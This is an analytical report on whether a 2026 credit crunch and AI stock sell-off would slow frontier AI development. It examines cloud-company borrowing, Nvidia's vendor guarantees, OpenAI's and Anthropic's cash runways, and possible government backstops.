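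Suppose the four largest cloud companies planned to borrow a third of the $935 billion that analysts expect them to spend in 2027, and lenders then refused to lend any of it. They would spend about $620 billion, roughly 15% less than in 2026. In the earlier example of a company with 15 units of compute, the company's stock of compute would be about three months behind plan by the end of the year. A neocloud that was refused loans in the same way might have to stop building altogether.

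### Which money would stop first

AI companies pay for compute in at least seven ways, listed here from the hardest for a credit crunch to stop to the easiest.

1. Operating cash is what a company's sales bring in after running costs. Lenders can't cut it off, though customers can. The five companies in PYMNTS's figures had almost $200 billion of it in one quarter.
2. Investment-grade bonds are the debts of companies that rating agencies think are unlikely to default. Hyperscalers sold more than $200 billion of bonds in the United States in 2026, according to Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*, a Swedish article on a report by the European Central Bank (ECB). A crunch would probably make this borrowing more expensive long before it became impossible.
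3. Bank loans are harder to replace, but a bank that has signed one must usually pay it out if the borrower meets the conditions. By June, euro-area banks had promised €24.3 billion to 165 large companies in the AI supply chain, which had not yet drawn €11 billion of it, according to UA.News' *ECB warns of AI borrowing and public debt risks in euro area*.
4. Private credit consists of loans from investment funds instead of banks. Many funds hold money that their investors can't withdraw quickly, but they often lend to riskier borrowers. The ECB warned in May that these loans to AI were growing rapidly, as The Asia Business Daily's *ECB* reported.
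5. Asset-backed securities are bonds that a particular pool of income repays, such as the rent from several data centres. Owners often need to sell new ones to pay off the old ones, and buyers can disappear within weeks.
6. Neocloud junk bonds have ratings below investment grade. CoreWeave has about $35 billion of debt of all kinds. Few projects earn enough to justify borrowing at the 18% yield that its bonds reached in November.
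7. Vendor financing means that a supplier lends to, invests in or guarantees the debts of its own customers. Nvidia's guarantees could cost it up to $118 billion, according to Observer's *Nvidia's Colette Kress Signals the End of No-Strings A.I. Financing* (2026).

The order is a judgement, and the last place is the most debatable. Nvidia has plenty of cash, and a credit crunch wouldn't release it from guarantees it has already signed. But it can stop offering new guarantees at any time, and it has the most reason to stop when its customers look weak.

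The amount of private credit and asset-backed securities funding AI data centres is hard to establish. In its *Financial Stability Review* (2026), a twice-yearly report on risks to the financial system, the ECB calls AI financing opaque because the companies own stakes in one another and promise to buy from and fund one another. These links also mean that losing one source of funding can lead to the loss of others. For example, a bank may lend to a neocloud only because Nvidia has guaranteed some of the neocloud's income, so if Nvidia stops providing guarantees, the bank stops lending too.

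The ECB is also concerned that the debts last longer than much of what they pay for, especially the chips. Suppose a neocloud borrows for ten years to buy chips that earn a good rent for five. Unless it repays the loan early, it will still owe money on the old chips when it needs to borrow for new ones. If lenders then refuse, the company can't replace its chips, and its compute stock shrinks. Debt could therefore prolong the slowdown after a boom, and the case for a delay of years requires a long slowdown.

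### One deal, from the tenant to the chip supplier

A planned data-centre campus in Pike County, Ohio, shows how these arrangements work. An affiliate of OpenAI will rent it for 20 years from SB Energy, a developer that the Japanese investment company SoftBank owns. The first leases cover 4.25 gigawatts, and one gigawatt is enough electricity for about 750,000 American homes. SB Energy expects to open the first 0.8 gigawatts in 2028.

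SB Energy must raise the money before it can collect any rent. According to Cyprus Mail's *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (2026), SB Energy had not settled the details in August, but it planned to raise money from shareholders first and then borrow the rest, probably through project loans and perhaps bonds. The borrower repays a project loan from the project's income, so the lender cares mostly about whether the tenant will pay rent for long enough.

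That is a lot to ask of a lab that has never been through a downturn at this size, so Nvidia agreed to share the risk. Nvidia will be the campus's only chip supplier and could earn up to $200 billion from the first 4.25 gigawatts. In return, it gave SB Energy guarantees of up to $105 billion.

These are residual-value guarantees, which promise that an asset will be worth at least a stated amount. According to *Nvidia to invest $1.5B, provide up to $105B guarantee* (Avcioglu, 2026), if OpenAI failed to pay, SB Energy would try to find another tenant or sell the building, and Nvidia would pay any shortfall between the proceeds and the guaranteed minimum. Nvidia could also take over the lease. In an invented example, if the guaranteed value of one lease were $20 billion and SB Energy recovered $14 billion, Nvidia would owe it $6 billion. OpenAI has promised to repay Nvidia, but that promise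 would be worth little if OpenAI were insolvent.

The timing of a default matters because the guarantees generally take effect only when a lease begins and the building is ready. Jon Peddie Research (2026) quotes Nvidia as expecting the first guarantees to take effect in its 2029 financial year, which starts in early 2028. If OpenAI ran out of money in 2027, lenders might stop paying for construction while Nvidia owed them nothing. The campus could then be left half-built and its compute never used.

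A default after 2028 would do less harm to AI progress, since the buildings would exist and another company could rent them. But the guarantees are for land, power and buildings, so someone else would still have to pay for any chips that OpenAI had not yet installed. If OpenAI failed because the whole industry was in trouble, few other tenants would want a campus of that size, and Nvidia would owe the most while its own sales were falling.

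### A choosier lender of last resort

Estimates of Nvidia's support for its customers vary widely because they include different promises. The $118 billion in the list consists of the $105 billion for Ohio, $9.5 billion of credit support for power and systems, and $3.5 billion for the land, power and buildings of neoclouds. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia Has Become a Banker to the AI Boom* gives a figure of about $230 billion, which includes as much as $125 billion of possible support for financing deals with Wall Street firms. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* gives the largest figure, but more than half of it is money Nvidia has promised to its own suppliers, mainly for memory and manufacturing.

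Nvidia often promises neoclouds that it will pay for a minimum share of a data centre's capacity if nobody else rents it. Fortune (2026) reports that this satisfies the banks, and that in exchange Nvidia takes part of the rent above that minimum. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said that the company was not making loans and that independent lenders still judged each deal on its merits. This is true, but it also means that each deal needs the agreement of both Nvidia and a bank.

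Nvidia began to pull back before the worst of the sell-off. It paused some deals in August, and in October its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told neocloud bosses to collect advance payments from their customers if they wanted Nvidia's chips, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's Days as an Open Checkbook for the AI Economy Are Numbered*. Huang resigned in November, and Kress, who took over temporarily, told investors that Nvidia would be "disciplined and selective in our support" for neoclouds. Mint's *Nvidia's 'selective' funding* notes that she did not announce a withdrawal.

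Her conditions were nevertheless strict. A neocloud must find its own financing and get the chips running before Nvidia's commitment takes effect, and it can lose the commitment if construction falls behind. Weaker borrowers must also show that they have customers, according to NDTV's *The Bank Of Nvidia Is Becoming More 'Disciplined', 'Rigorous'*. These rules make sense for Nvidia, but they remove support from the projects that most need it. The board reinstated Huang on 23 November, and he might relax the terms, although he had started the retreat himself.

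An analyst at the bank UBS estimated that a retreat by Nvidia could take $50 billion or more out of the market. Fifty billion dollars is about 7% of what the four largest cloud companies were expected to spend in 2026, so a retreat would hurt the neoclouds far more than total investment.

Vendor financing has ended badly before. During the dot-com bubble, the telecom-equipment maker Lucent lent small, risky network operators money to buy its products and guaranteed their loans from other lenders. Nvidia is much better protected, with more than $80 billion of cash and securities in the summer of 2026. But its sales figures, like Lucent's, include purchases that customers might not have made without its help, which is more worrying.

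### The sell-off in order

Trouble appeared in debt markets before share prices peaked. Companies worldwide sold $113 billion of AI-related debt in June 2026 but only $23 billion in September, according to Financial Times figures that Mills cites. This 80% fall may exaggerate the trend because it compares only two months. The Nasdaq Composite did not reach its record until 6 October.

Investors soon turned against CoreWeave. By the middle of October the yield on its bonds had passed 15% and its shares had fallen 15.5%, though the shares recovered after Huang spoke up for the company. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan, confirmed that his bank was becoming more careful about lending. Firmus, another cloud company that Nvidia supports, shelved a share offering that it had hoped would value it at more than $30 billion.

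At the end of October Alphabet reported that it had spent more than its operations brought in. By 25 November its shares were about 35% below their mid-year level, according to CNA, even though it is one of the industry's richest companies.

Politics then made data centres harder to build. In the American midterm elections on 3 November, voters favoured restrictions in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, NDTV Profit reported. Share prices rose the next day, but on 5 November the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, which left it 11.9% below its record, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026). The chipmaker AMD lost 17.3% that day, while Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet each lost between 2% and 4%. The difference makes sense, because a cloud company that can't build a data centre keeps the money it would have spent, while its supplier loses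 a sale.

The Nasdaq then fell 10% in the week to 20 November, its worst week since 2020. Croucher lists several causes, including Huang's resignation over a personal scandal, rising interest rates, and Anthropic's first week as a listed company. Investors also had unusually many new shares to buy. ECB staff expected American companies to raise about $212 billion from initial public offerings in 2026, up from about $44 billion in 2025, according to Realtid.

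Huang's return on 23 November sent Nvidia's shares up sharply, but the relief lasted about a day. On 25 November CoreWeave's bond yield reached almost 18%, and Anthropic's shares traded 11% below the price the company had sold them for a week earlier.

A longer recovery followed. On 3 December Anthropic's shares hit a record and shares in many chip and memory companies were still recovering, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/Aktien New York Schluss* (2026). Some traders thought people who had bet against these shares were buying them back to limit their losses, which would make the recovery a poor guide to opinion about AI.

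Share prices fell again on 4 December. Nvidia lost 7.8% after a report that it would miss the deadline for filing its quarterly accounts, and Oracle dropped to its lowest price in more than three years. News that OpenAI's annualized revenue had barely changed in two months also disappointed investors, Xinhua reported. The Nasdaq Composite closed about 12% below its October record. After a month of sharp swings, it was almost exactly where it had closed on 5 November.

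Rising interest rates could keep up the pressure even without more bad news about AI. The US government was paying about 5% to borrow for ten years, and traders saw a 95% chance that the Federal Reserve, the central bank, would raise its rate again on 9 December. Everyone else pays more than the government, so a data centre built with borrowed money has to earn a higher return to be worth building than one did a year ago.

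### The reply that earnings stayed strong

Many analysts thought the market was overreacting, because the companies selling AI equipment were doing extremely well. Nvidia's quarterly revenue doubled to $115.8 billion, a record $7.8 billion above the company's forecast. Revenue at the memory maker SK Hynix more than quadrupled. Analysts raised their forecasts of 2027 earnings at TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips, by 7% in one month. The brokerage JM Financial concluded that this was "not an earnings sell-off" and blamed the cost of borrowing, political resistance to building data centres, and the quality of the financing.

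If that diagnosis is right, the sell-off is only weak evidence that AI has disappointed its users. According to Croucher, even the ECB accepts that hyperscalers' earnings have broadly kept pace with expectations, though it compares the rapid shift towards debt with both the dot-com and the subprime mortgage bubbles.

But strong earnings at a chip supplier show mainly that its customers could pay for chips this quarter, not that they can earn the money back. A supplier's sales can look excellent until credit runs out. The ECB similarly warns that circular financing makes underlying demand hard to gauge. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* that the ECB also counts more than $4 trillion of AI commitments outside the balance sheets of large technology companies. That is well above the $2.8 trillion that Moody's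 counted for five companies.

The research firm Gartner is more pessimistic about whether companies will earn their money back. In October it forecast that AI providers would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn no more than $3.6 trillion in related revenue by then, according to Mills. Gartner thinks companies may have to write down more than $4 trillion of this spending by the end of 2032 if they keep investing at their current pace.

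Comparing the two totals is a rough test. A data centre that opens in 2030 adds its whole cost to the $7 trillion but hardly any revenue to the $3.6 trillion, which makes the gap look too large. But the revenue has to cover electricity and staff as well as the investment, which makes the gap look too small. Gartner also expects more than 80% of neoclouds to stop operating independently by 2030. This may matter less for AI progress than it sounds, because a larger company that bought a failed neocloud would presumably keep its chips running.

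### What has happened to building

Construction has so far suffered far less than prices. Most of the troubled projects have struggled to raise money, which does not mean they have been cancelled. The forecast by the technology analyst Dan Ives in the table comes from *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026).

| Project | What changed | Compute involved | Source |
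|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's campus in Ohio | Nvidia halved its planned commitment before signing in August | 4.25 gigawatts with a guarantee, and another 3.8 that Nvidia may or may not support | Tom's Hardware, Avcioglu |
| A $45 billion data centre for Anthropic in West Virginia | The neocloud Nscale was still looking for financial backing in November | Probably about 1 gigawatt or less | Hindustan Times |
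| An Oracle data-centre campus | About $18 billion of bank loans came under stress | Unclear | Mills |
| 800–1,000 planned AI data centres in the US | Ives expects at least 10% to drop out after the elections | 80–100 sites | Oreskovic |

The figure for West Virginia is a rough estimate. Nvidia expects to earn about $38–47 billion for each gigawatt it supplies to OpenAI, so $45 billion would pay for around one gigawatt of chips, or less if the money also has to cover the building.

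The Ohio campus is the largest project in the table, but its first buildings will not open until 2028, so trouble there can't reduce the compute available to OpenAI in 2027.

Ives's forecast is a guess about permits, made two days after the vote. Some of the projects may move abroad, and Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said every hyperscaler was considering whether to build outside the United States. Even if 10% of the planned compute disappeared and nobody replaced it, the industry would make up the difference in one to two months at the growth rates used earlier. Ives still expected big technology companies to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027, with much slower growth in 2028.

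## Whether loss-making AI companies would survive a funding drought

OpenAI's campus in Ohio will be useful only if OpenAI can pay the rent when the first buildings open in 2028. OpenAI could probably last until then without new investors, but only by scaling back its plans. Anthropic could last longer because its sales roughly cover its costs.

A company's runway is how long it can operate before it runs out of money:

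runway = cash / yearly cash burn

Cash burn is how much more money goes out than comes in. A company that has $10 billion and burns $5 billion a year has a runway of two years. That holds only if the burn stays the same, which it rarely does at a fast-growing company.

### OpenAI's runway

OpenAI expects to burn about $45 billion in 2026, roughly 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). At either rate, the $130 billion it reported at the end of September would last about three years.

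That runway estimate assumes the $130 billion is all cash. OpenAI described it only as money on its balance sheet, which could include investments that are hard to sell. If a tenth of it were unavailable, OpenAI would run out of money about four months sooner.

The 2027 forecast also assumes that revenue triples from $35 billion to $105 billion, as Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*. With that revenue and a burn of $40 billion, OpenAI would spend $145 billion. If it spent that much but took in only $50 billion, its annualized revenue in November, it would burn $95 billion. In practice it would spend somewhat less, because fewer sales would require fewer chips.

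The table shows how much the runway depends on revenue and on OpenAI's compute commitments of about $750 billion. The only cost included in the last two rows is these commitments, spread evenly at about $176 billion a year until the end of 2030.

| Assumption | Yearly burn | Runway from September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Burn stays at the 2027 forecast | $40 billion | 3.3 years |
| Burn stays at the 2026 level | $45 billion | 2.9 years |
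| Spending as planned for 2027, revenue of $50 billion | $95 billion | 1.4 years |
| Commitments spread evenly, revenue of $105 billion | $71 billion | 1.8 years |
| Commitments spread evenly, revenue of $50 billion | $126 billion | 1 year |

The payments will come later than the last two rows assume. OpenAI plans to spend only about $170 billion in total between October 2026 and the end of 2027. Even if all of that went towards the commitments, about $580 billion would remain for the next three years, or more than $190 billion a year. If OpenAI met its 2027 forecast and started 2028 with about $75 billion in cash, but revenue then stayed at $105 billion, the compute bills alone would use up its cash before the end of the year.

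OpenAI has always planned to rely on new funding. Dina reports that in July it told investors its free cash flow would total minus $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. If about $30 billion of that outflow had occurred by September, OpenAI would need roughly $120 billion more than it has, even if everything went to plan.

However, some of the commitments may not be firm. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* that critics have questioned the reliability of OpenAI's non-binding spending commitments. If OpenAI can walk away from some of them, it could survive longer, but its suppliers can count on less revenue.

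### Signs of strain

OpenAI is already finding it harder to raise money. In September it sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By early November it had secured about $11 billion, according to the Israeli news site ynet (2026). By December it was seeking a total of $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had given investors more time to decide. The remaining $9 billion would pay for less than three months of the cash OpenAI is forecast to burn in 2027, so failing to raise it would matter mostly as a warning to other investors and lenders. Borrowing is already expensive for OpenAI because it has no credit rating from the major agencies.

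Anthropic's public offering probably made it even harder for OpenAI to raise money, since OpenAI was asking many of the same investors. One investor told the Financial Times that OpenAI lost the most from the offering.

OpenAI has also moved its listing to the first half of 2027. The sell-off doesn't fully explain the move, because in August OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had told staff to expect a listing in 2027 or sooner (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*).

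Hindustan Times (2026) attributes much of OpenAI's revenue shortfall to the weak reception of its latest model, GPT-6.2, so the financial climate is not the only cause. A better model could bring growth back, if OpenAI can afford to train one.

The slowdown is easy to exaggerate because two very different figures for OpenAI's revenue were reported a month apart. A report in September put its annualized revenue at nearly $70 billion, but in October OpenAI gave a figure of about $50 billion. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) says this was $20 billion less than OpenAI had told investors a month earlier. The difference doesn't mean that sales had collapsed, because the lower figure was also for September, as The Standard notes.

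The reason for the gap is unclear, but OpenAI's third-quarter revenue of $10 billion fits the lower figure much better. At $70 billion a year, September would have brought in $5.8 billion. July and August would then have averaged $2.1 billion each, so monthly sales would have had to nearly triple in September. The higher figure may have come from extending a burst of use after GPT-6 launched in September to a whole year. It might also have included money that cloud companies keep when they sell OpenAI's models. OpenAI normally counts only its own share of some of these sales, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), a Russian article on its results.

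### Anthropic's stronger position

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI's operating loss was $10.9 billion, or about $13.5 billion including employees' pay in shares. The companies' revenue figures aren't fully comparable, because Anthropic counts all the money from sales through cloud partners, including the partners' share. This should affect the losses less, since Anthropic also counts that share as a cost.

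Anthropic's loss included a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without it, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. A compute shortage also contributed to the loss, because Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at a high price to meet customer demand, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026).

ynet reports that Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used over the first nine months of 2026. That figure excludes capital expenditure, so free cash flow may not have been positive. But a company in this position could continue at roughly its present size for years without new investors.

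It also has plenty of money. It held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, then raised $81 billion in its November offering and another $26 billion in a private sale of shares. The private buyers were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, according to Playtech's *OpenAI își crește veniturile cu 50%, dar pierde și mai mulți bani* (2026), a Romanian article. So about a quarter of the new money came from companies that supply the AI industry, which might be unable to invest again in a bust.

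Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price in late November but were 45% above it by 3 December. The company kept the $81 billion it had raised throughout. If the shares had stayed low, Anthropic would have had to sell more of the company to raise the same amount next time.

Anthropic may well need more money, because it has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on compute. Only about $70 billion is due within 12 months, which is roughly its annual revenue at its third-quarter pace. The total equals about 13 years of revenue at that pace, compared with about 19 years for OpenAI's commitments at OpenAI's own third-quarter pace. OpenAI also has to pay by the end of the decade, while some of Anthropic's contracts run much longer, including a 20-year lease on a campus in Kentucky, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

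Anthropic therefore has more time than OpenAI, but it still depends on growth. Its price cuts and contract discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research Partners, thinks Anthropic could return to profit for a quarter or two and then start losing money again.

### Labs with a rich parent or a smaller bill

xAI can draw on its owner, SpaceX, which raised $75 billion in its public offering in June, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). SpaceX also rents computers to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year. But SpaceX plans to spend up to $88 billion in 2026, so it too relies on investors. If Anthropic cancelled its contract, SpaceX would lose the income but get the chips back, and xAI could use them for its own research.

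Smaller labs need far less money, so a single rich backer could keep one going. The French lab Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, mostly from the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. OpenAI burns that much cash in a little over two weeks.

The Chinese lab Zhipu looked more fragile when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. It had lost about 2.4 billion yuan ($330 million) in the first half of 2025 on revenue of about 190 million yuan, and the listing raised about $560 million. At that rate, the money raised would have covered its losses for less than a year. Even if these labs survived, they would do little to sustain frontier progress unless they could also pay for much larger training runs.

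### What Amazon cut after 2000

A company can survive losing investors' confidence if it raised enough money beforehand and can slow its cash losses. Amazon, then a loss-making online shop, sold €690 million of bonds in February 2000, weeks before the dot-com crash. By autumn 2001 its shares had lost more than 90% of their peak value.

Amazon ended 2000 with about $1.1 billion in cash and securities. It had used about $265 million on operations and capital expenditure that year, so at that rate its reserves would have lasted roughly four years. Even so, in January 2001 it announced that it would cut 1,300 jobs, about 15% of its staff. It reduced capital expenditure from $135 million in 2000 to $50 million in 2001, and spending on technology and content from $269 million in 2000 to $241 million in 2001 and $216 million in 2002. It reported its first quarterly profit at the end of 2001.

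OpenAI would find a funding drought harder to survive than Amazon did after the dot-com crash. Most of Amazon's bonds weren't due until 2008 or later, whereas OpenAI's largest compute bills start within a couple of years. Amazon could also spend less on technology without losing many customers, because they mainly wanted books and other goods. A frontier lab that stopped improving its models might quickly lose customers to a lab that kept improving.

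### What a lab can do when the money stops

Raising prices would do the least harm to research if customers stayed, but keeping them looks difficult at the moment. OpenAI has cut the prices of its latest models to win customers, as Jin reports in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. A funding drought might end the price war, because labs could no longer use investors' money to sell below cost. But customers could still switch to open models, which they can run themselves. Pinterest said that open models trained on its own data had cut the cost of some tasks by more than 92%.

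A lab can also limit free use. Only about 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users pay, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Advertising to the other 1.1 billion or so brings in $3 billion a year at the current pace, which is less than $3 per free user. Stricter limits on the heaviest free users would therefore cost OpenAI little revenue and release chips for research or paying customers. The saving might be modest, since free users' share of compute may be much smaller than their share of users. OpenAI would also lose some future subscribers.

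Cutting research is quicker, because a lab can cancel an experiment without the agreement of customers or landlords. It also slows frontier AI most directly. OpenAI spent about $20.9 billion in the third quarter by the measure it gave investors, so with the same revenue it would have had to cut its costs by just over half to break even. Some of that spending goes to serving paying customers, so research would probably have to shrink by more than half. Anthropic would have had to cut its costs by only about 3% to break even.

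If a lab's research compute normally grows 4x a year, halving it returns it to its level of six months earlier. The delay to the frontier could be smaller, because if OpenAI cut its research while Anthropic and Google continued, one of them could still release the next major advance on time. The delay could be longer if a drought forced several labs to cut at once, or if the remaining labs felt less pressure to hurry.

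AI companies may also postpone models for safety reasons. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next frontier model, from November to January. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, he wanted more time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) from theft and to improve its alignment with human values. He said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work.

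The announcement came only 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, and nothing in it suggests a shortage of money. Any later estimate of how much a bust slowed AI should therefore exclude these six weeks.

### Renegotiating compute contracts

A lab with too many commitments can ask its suppliers for lower payments or more time to pay. In a glut, a landlord may prefer half the rent to an empty building. The lab also has some bargaining power if its largest suppliers need it. Broadcom, Google, SpaceX and Amazon have a strong reason to keep Anthropic in business because more than half of its commitments are to them, and Google and Amazon are also shareholders.

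Suppliers may also owe money if a lab fails. Cape Fear Advisors describes a company that borrowed about $35 billion to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion of this debt, so it might accept later payments from Anthropic rather than repay the lenders itself. Nvidia would similarly join OpenAI's talks over the Ohio campus because it has guaranteed part of the leases' value.

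A lab that pays lower rent keeps its chips, so its research doesn't slow. Giving up unopened data centres does slow research, but only from the time they would have opened. A lab that gives up a lease for 2029 could continue its current experiments but have much less compute in 2029 than it had planned.

A company could also pass a contract to someone else. In September Friar said that a computer OpenAI had bought a year earlier could sell for three to five times what it had paid, as 赵 reported in *OpenAI CFO：当AI让一切“经验”贬值，什么才是企业的稀缺品？*. At such prices OpenAI could have sold spare compute at a large profit. But in a drought many labs would be trying to sell at the same time, and November's falling rents suggest that this profit could disappear quickly.

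### Selling the lab or losing its staff

If none of this is enough, a richer company can take over the lab, or hire its researchers without buying it. For example, the AI lab Inflection raised $1.3 billion in June 2023. Nine months later, Microsoft hired two of its founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and most of its roughly 70 employees. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Inflection survived as a company selling AI to businesses, but it stopped competing to build the most capable models.

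Its researchers continued their work at Microsoft, with some interruption. Suleyman's division released its first large general-purpose language model trained entirely at Microsoft, MAI-1-preview, in August 2025, 17 months after the move. The move probably explains only part of this gap, because Microsoft had access to OpenAI's models and so had less need to build its own.

Inflection's case supports the view that a bust would cause only a short delay, but Inflection failed as an independent lab during a boom, when Microsoft had plenty of money and was buying more chips every year. OpenAI is far larger, and a buyer of the whole company would also take on its compute commitments. A buyer could avoid those commitments by hiring the researchers and licensing the models instead, but the data center owners would then lose OpenAI as a customer.

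Of the large cloud companies, Microsoft is the most likely to be able to afford such a deal, since its free cash flow is still positive. In a bust, however, it might want OpenAI's staff and customers but not want to pay for research on the same scale. Frontier research would slow if the buyer returned most of the rented chips. If it kept them, the combined lab could stop running duplicate experiments and use more compute for a single training run than either company could have alone.

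## Whether governments and sovereign funds would pay instead

If no company could afford to rescue a failing lab, a government or a sovereign wealth fund, which invests a state's money, might do so. Public money could keep one or two labs running, but at present levels it is far too small to replace what the largest technology companies spend on data centres.

If the four largest American cloud companies halved the roughly $730 billion that analysts expected them to spend in 2026, the gap would be about $365 billion a year. The table compares this gap with some public spending on AI and chips. The Chinese figure is Bank of America's estimate for 2025. The Gulf figure, from the research firm Global SWF, covers all investments by five large Gulf funds in 2024, across all industries.

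| Public money | Amount a year | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| The US government's Intel deal, if it made one like it every year | $8.9 billion | 2% |
| Pentagon contracts with four frontier labs | Up to $0.8 billion | 0.2% |
| The EU's plan for AI "gigafactories", spread over five years | About $5 billion | 1% |
| Chinese government spending on AI infrastructure | $56 billion | 15% |
| All investments by five Gulf funds | $82 billion | 22% |

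Together these sums would fill about 42% of the gap, but only if the Gulf funds spent money on nothing else and China paid for its rivals' data centres. The EU plans up to five sites with around 100,000 advanced chips each, and relies partly on private investors. European governments could easily rescue a lab the size of Mistral, but not one the size of OpenAI.

Governments could find much more if they wanted to. The $365 billion gap is about 5% of what the US federal government spends in a year. At their peaks, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost about 0.4% of American GDP, which would now be roughly $125 billion a year, or a third of the gap. But borrowing has become expensive. The yield on ten-year US government debt passed 5% in 2026 for the first time since 2007, according to newmoney's Greek article *Μπέσεντ*. At that rate, borrowing the full $365 billion would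 add about $18 billion a year in interest.

### The 2025 dispute over a backstop

On 5 November 2025, OpenAI's Sarah Friar told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company hoped banks, private equity firms and perhaps governments would help finance its chips. She spoke of a federal "backstop", meaning a guarantee that would let OpenAI borrow more at a lower interest rate. Later that day she wrote that the word had muddied her point and that OpenAI was not seeking a federal guarantee.

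David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, replied the next day that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He wrote that the country had at least five major frontier labs, so if one failed, others would take its place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres, although it had discussed guarantees for American chip factories. But in a letter to the White House nine days before Friar spoke, OpenAI had proposed extending a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centres.

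Sacks's argument is good when a single lab fails because of its own mistakes, but weaker in a bust, when the other labs may be short of money too.

### What the American government could offer

Loan guarantees would be the most efficient use of public money. When the US government guarantees a loan, its budget counts only the expected loss. If that were 10%, Congress could guarantee $365 billion of borrowing by setting aside $36.5 billion. A guarantee that cut a neocloud's interest rate from 18% to 6% would reduce its annual interest on a $10 billion loan from $1.8 billion to $600 million.

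But a guarantee helps only companies that want to borrow. Although it could end a credit crunch, it would not help a hyperscaler that had stopped building because its customers were leaving. The government's existing loan programmes help AI mostly by financing electricity supply. In November 2025, for example, the Energy Department lent $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, whose power Microsoft has agreed to buy.

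The Trump administration has often taken shares in companies instead. It has stakes in 41, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. In August 2025 it agreed to put $8.9 billion into the chipmaker Intel. Of this, $5.7 billion came from grants the government had already awarded but not paid, and $3.2 billion from an existing programme called Secure Enclave, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026). So the deal mainly changed the terms of existing support.

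Intel's board felt it had little choice. Primack (2026), in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*, quotes board papers in which a government lawyer warned Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". According to the papers, the administration could also help Intel with customers. Such help might be worth more than a share purchase to a cloud company with empty data centres.

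In late November 2026 Trump said it was "probably not too late" for the government to take a stake in Nvidia, according to Mint's *'Maybe I should do it'* (2026). White House officials then said people should take his comments seriously. But a stake would do little for AI progress, because Nvidia already has plenty of cash. If the government bought existing shares, the money would go to the shareholders who sold them.

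Mint also cites a July report that Altman had discussed offering the government 5% of OpenAI. His idea was for AI companies to contribute shares to a public fund so that Americans could benefit from AI's growth. OpenAI's 5% would be worth about $63 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation it was seeking by December, but giving the shares away would not raise any money for chips.

Defence contracts are a more direct source of income. *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance*, a 2025 comment from the London think tank Chatham House, predicts that struggling AI companies will pursue military and intelligence work because government spending is reliable. In summer 2025, the Pentagon awarded Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. OpenAI's contract would cover less than one day of its spending at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. Defence work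 would have to grow enormously to pay for frontier training.

Tax relief already exists, but it helps least in a bust. Since 2025, American companies have been able to deduct the full cost of new equipment from taxable profits in the year they buy it. With a corporate tax rate of 21%, a profitable company that buys $10 billion of chips saves $2.1 billion in tax immediately instead of over several years. A lab that is losing money has no tax to save, and a company that halves its purchases also halves its deduction.

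The tax credit OpenAI proposed would help more, because the government can pay the existing version in cash to companies that owe no tax. If the cloud companies were still spending $365 billion a year after the cut, a 35% credit on all of it would cost about $128 billion a year.

### Washington's response to the sell-off

Since AI shares began to fall, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has mostly played down the danger. On 21 October he dismissed the idea that the AI boom posed "systemic" risks to the economy (Ruberry, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears*, 2026). In an interview a month later, he blamed the sell-off on the Democrats' position on data centres and on hawkish remarks from the Federal Reserve, and said demand for Nvidia's chips was nearly unlimited (CBS News, *Transcript*, 2026).

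His strongest hint of support came on 20 November, when he called American labs "our shield" against foreign AI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026) reported that he said they had to keep their lead through innovation, access to the best chips and "smart policy". This commits the government to very little, because "smart policy" could mean anything from export controls to a cash rescue.

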